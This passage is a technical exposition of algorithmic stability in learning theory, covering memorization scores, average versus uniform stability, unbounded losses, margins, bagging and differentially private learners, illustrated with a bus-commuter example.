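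In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang estimated how much networks memorize individual examples by training thousands of networks on random subsets of the data. An example's memorization score is the probability that a network predicts its given label when the example is in the training set, minus that probability when it is not. Unusual and mislabelled images often had high scores, and removing high-scoring images reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Averaged over the training set, the exact score equals the leave-one-out error minus the training error. This average can be small even when a few examples have scores near 1.

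John Morris and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that GPT-style models can memorize about 3.6 bits of training data per parameter. A model of fixed size can therefore store fewer bits per example, on average, as its training set grows. This average does not bound β, because a model can still use many bits to store one unusual example.

A model can fit its training data exactly and still have good stability on average. When a kernel method has no penalty, many models can fit the data exactly. Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020) showed in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability* that the one with the smallest norm minimizes a bound on an average form of leave-one-out stability. The bound depends on the condition number of the kernel matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the labels can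 affect the fit.

### The average that has to vanish

By the swapping argument, the average gap equals the average drop in the loss on an example when that example replaces another in the training sample. If the gap vanishes in probability, this average drop must also tend to zero, but it need not do so at any particular rate.

When the commuter chooses between the two rules and each bus is late independently with probability 1/2, the gap is |s − 1/2|, where s is the fraction of late buses in m rides. The gap averages about 0.4/√m, or 0.004 for 10,000 rides. The average change is therefore also about 0.004, even though β = 1.

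Stability of the risk does not guarantee that the gap vanishes. Kutin and Niyogi describe a learner for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. It copies the label of the nearest training point if that point is within a tiny distance, and predicts 1 everywhere else. If that distance is 1/m², replacing one example changes the predictions on a region of length at most 4/m², so the risk barely changes. But the learner reproduces every training label while its risk is almost that of always predicting 1, so the gap stays near 1/2 if half the labels are −1. The instability is all at the training points, where the average above measures it.

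Even a small average change at the right place can hide a large gap, since positive and negative changes may cancel. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoided this by averaging the absolute change in the loss at a training example when that example is removed. They call the result pointwise hypothesis stability. If its value is h′, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R_emp + √((M² + 12Mmh′)/(2mδ)).

This bound tends to zero at a fixed δ whenever h′ does. For h′ = 1/√m, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.35 with a million examples. But the bound grows as 1/√δ, so lowering δ to 10^(−6) raises it to 77.

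Some such weakening of the bound is unavoidable without further assumptions. For example, a learner could check whether the first recorded ride left at exactly midnight, which has probability q. If it did, the learner memorizes the whole record and predicts "on time" for any other ride. Otherwise, it always predicts "on time". If a fair coin flip decides whether each bus is late, and no two recorded departures are alike, removing a ride changes the loss at that ride only when the learner memorized the record and the bus was late, so h′ = q/2. But with probability q = 2h′, the training error is 0 and the risk is 1/2, so any valid bound that uses only h′ and m must be at least about 1/2 for every δ below 2h′. Uniform stability rules out this learner because its β is 1. Excluding such learners is how uniform stability can give bounds that grow only with log(1/δ).

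### Where stability and learning are equivalent

For learners that nearly minimize the training loss, cancellation isn't a problem. Their training loss cannot be much higher than that of the best model in the class, and the best model's training loss is close to its risk. The gap can therefore be far above zero but not far below it, except on rare samples. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) turn this into the bound

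average |gap| ≤ a + 2e + 2M/√m,

where a is the size of the average change from the swapping argument and e is the average amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum. The average excess risk is at most a + e. Both results hold whatever the rate at which a tends to zero.

In a 2002 memo that led to a 2006 paper, Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues showed that, for learners that minimize the training loss, a form of leave-one-out stability is necessary and sufficient for the risk to approach the lowest attainable value. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the argument for necessity assumed that a problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. That is true of ordinary classification and regression, but not of every learning problem.

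Their counterexample uses weight vectors of length at most 1 with infinitely many coordinates. Each example makes a random half of the coordinates visible, and the loss is the length of the visible part of the weight vector. The zero vector is the best choice, but after any finite sample, some coordinate has never been visible. A vector with weight 1 on that coordinate has zero training loss and a risk of 1/2. Adding a small term to the loss makes every minimizer of the training loss this bad, no matter how much data there is. The problem is still convex, so adding the penalty λ‖w‖² makes the learner stable and able to learn.

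Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then proved an equivalence between learnability and a form of stability, without requiring uniform convergence. A problem is learnable if some learner's average excess risk tends to zero at the same rate for all distributions. This is possible exactly when some learner both approaches the minimum training loss on all distributions and is stable on average, meaning that the effect of replacing one training example on the loss at a test point, averaged over the m positions in the sample, tends to zero. This average must vanish even for the worst choice of sample, replacement and test point.

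Stability averaged over positions is a much weaker condition than uniform stability. In the proof, any learner is trained on only √m of the m examples. With 10,000 examples, 100 go into training and the other 9,900 have no effect. Replacing one of the 100 may change a loss by M, so the uniform stability parameter β can equal M, but the average effect over all positions is at most M/100. The average size of the gap is at most 3M/√m, or 0.03M, because the 9,900 unused examples act as a test set. The drawback is that the model learns from just 100 examples.

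The equivalence concerns whether a good stable learner exists, so it does not imply that every good learner is stable. Suppose a learner must output a finite set of numbers and loses 1 on each draw that falls in the set. If it outputs its own training sample, its training loss is 1. For a continuous distribution, a new draw matches an old one with probability 0, so the risk is 0, the lowest possible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this learner to all distributions by making it output the empty set if any number appears twice. The extended learner learns the problem even though its gap can be −1 at every sample size.

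Alabdulmohsin (2015) showed in *Algorithmic Stability and Uniform Generalization* that a suitable form of stability is equivalent to a stronger requirement, generalization under all parametric loss functions at once.

### Losses with no upper limit

Uniform stability also fails when a single extreme example can change the prediction without limit. If rides can last any length of time, replacing one duration yᵢ with yᵢ′ moves the commuter's mean prediction by |yᵢ − yᵢ′|/m, which has no upper bound. The typical effect may still be small if very long rides are rare enough.

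For such learners, Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Stability beyond bounded differences*, assume that replacing zᵢ with zᵢ′ changes any loss by at most β · H(zᵢ, zᵢ′). For the mean predictor, β = 1/m and H is the difference between the two durations. H may be unbounded, but the average of its p-th power must be finite for some p ≥ 2. They make a similar assumption about how much the loss varies between test points. One part of their bound behaves like McDiarmid's inequality, and the other grows as δ^(−1/p) because of rare, very large changes. With p = 4 and δ = 0.0001, that factor is 10.

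Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues note that their bound vanishes only if β falls faster than the old threshold of 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors. They present this requirement as a tradeoff for weaker assumptions. The threshold comes from combining m separate effects as McDiarmid's inequality does.

The gap itself does not need such a fast β. In the earlier covariance argument, replacing another example zⱼ now changes gᵢ by at most 2β · H(zⱼ, zⱼ′). Since different examples are independent, the covariance of gᵢ and gⱼ is at most 4β² times the square of the average of H. The rest of the argument goes through and gives

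√E[gap²] ≤ 4β · √E[H²] + √(V/m),

where V is the average variance of the learned model's loss on new examples. If E[H²] and V stay bounded, the gap vanishes in probability whenever β tends to zero, as it does for bounded losses. Chebyshev's inequality then gives a dependence of 1/√δ, so the bound of Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues can still be better for small δ when β falls quickly and p is large.

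### Margins

Measuring a learner's errors with the ramp loss described earlier can restore uniform stability without changing the learner, if the score behind the classification is stable. For nearest neighbours with labels ±1, the score can be the average label of the k neighbours. Replacing one example changes this score by at most 2/k, so the ramp loss with margin γ has β ≤ 2/(kγ). With 10,000 examples, k = 100 and γ = 0.5, this is 0.04, although the error-counting loss still has β = 1. The resulting bound applies to the ramp loss, which counts a correct prediction as a partial error if the vote was narrow.

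Bousquet and Elisseeff also let the user choose γ after seeing the data. This multiplies β by e in their bound and adds a term that grows only with log log(1/γ). Margins do not help a learner that chooses between two fixed rules, because its score jumps as abruptly as its label.

### Averaging over subsamples

Bagging trains a base learner on many random subsamples, or bags, and averages the predictions. If each bag contains a fraction f of the data, each example appears in a fraction f of all possible bags, and replacing it affects only those bags. For predictions between 0 and 1 and the absolute loss, the average over all possible bags therefore has β ≤ f for any base learner. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2023) shows that this bound cannot be improved in general, because a base learner that memorizes its bag reaches f. *Stable Policy Learning*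 (2026) gives the same factor, also sharp in the worst case, for bagged rules that decide who should receive a treatment.

The 2002 theorem gives a vanishing bound for bagging only if the bags grow more slowly than √m, which means fewer than about 100 examples per bag when m = 10,000. Later bounds require only that the bags grow more slowly than m, so bags of size m/ln m are enough, or about 1,090 examples out of 10,000.

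In practice, bags often contain a constant fraction of the data. The β of bagging then need not fall as m grows, but Soloff and colleagues proved that most examples have little effect on any given prediction. Suppose each example enters a bag independently with probability f. Removing example i changes the averaged prediction by the covariance between a bag's prediction and the presence of example i in the bag, divided by 1 − f. Because predictions are bounded and examples enter independently, the squares of the m covariances add up to at most f(1 − f)/4, so the squared changes add up to at most f/(4(1 − f)).

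For half-size bags, the squared changes therefore add up to at most 1/4 however large m is, and the average change is at most 1/(2√m). With 10,000 examples, the average change is at most 0.005, and at most 1% of the examples can move a given prediction by more than 0.05. The result needs no assumptions about the data or the base learner, and its order is optimal. It applies when predictions are averaged over all possible bags. Guaranteeing the same order with random bags requires about as many bags as examples, which Soloff and colleagues call typically unrealistic.

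The simulations used 10,000 bags, each half the size of the training set. Single regression trees violated the stability guarantee, as did barely regularized logistic regression with 500 examples and 200 inputs. The bagged versions of both satisfied it. With 1,000 examples, logistic regression was stable without bagging.

The training error can still be unreliable under this average guarantee, because the guarantee holds for a test point fixed before choosing the example to remove. For example, suppose a fair coin flip determines whether each bus is late, and the base learner memorizes its bag and predicts "on time" for all other rides. The bagged prediction at a late training ride is f, since only the learners whose bags contain the ride predict "late". The average training loss is (1 − f)/2 and the risk is 1/2, so the gap is f/2. With half-size bags, the gap is 1/4 for every m. Soloff and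 colleagues therefore recommend the leave-one-out error for bagging, as for nearest neighbours.

Soloff and colleagues cite a result of Kim and Barber that nearly rules out testing a learner for stability as an alternative to bagging, when the test treats the learner as a black box. Suppose the test has only as much data as the learner trains on and may wrongly declare an unstable learner stable at most 5% of the time. If stability means that at most 1% of examples have a large effect, the test correctly declares a stable learner stable at most 5.05% of the time.

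### Private learners

Differential privacy, which served earlier as a tool in a proof, can also make the learner itself stable by adding randomness. Replacing one example changes the probability of any output, and therefore the average loss at any point over the learner's own randomness, by a factor of at most e^ε. Since this average is at most M,

β ≤ M · (e^ε − 1),

which is close to Mε when ε is small. So ε may tend to zero at any speed.

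The commuter can use the exponential mechanism described earlier to choose between the two rules. It picks each rule with probability proportional to exp(−ε · mistakes/2), where "mistakes" is the rule's error count on the record. One ride changes each count by at most 1, so the choice is ε-differentially private. With 10,000 rides and ε = 0.01, β falls from 1 to about 0.01. If one rule makes 2,000 fewer mistakes, the commuter picks the worse one with probability about 0.00005. When the counts are close, the choice is nearly random, but the worse rule then makes few extra mistakes. On average, randomizing raises the training error by at most 0.56/(εm), or 0.0056 here. As with the regularization strength λ, balancing stability against fit makes both ε and β of order 1/√m.

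This β describes the loss averaged over the learner's random choice. Averaging can hide large gaps on single runs, as it does for the earlier learner that tosses a coin to decide whether to reverse its stored answers. That learner is not private, because its output reveals the stored answers up to a reversal.

Privacy also limits memorization. Suppose a private classifier gets 99% of its training labels right for every possible labelling. By the label-flipping argument, changing one training label must raise the average probability of predicting the new label at that point from at most 0.01 to at least 0.99. This requires e^ε ≥ 99, so ε must be at least about 4.6 at every sample size.
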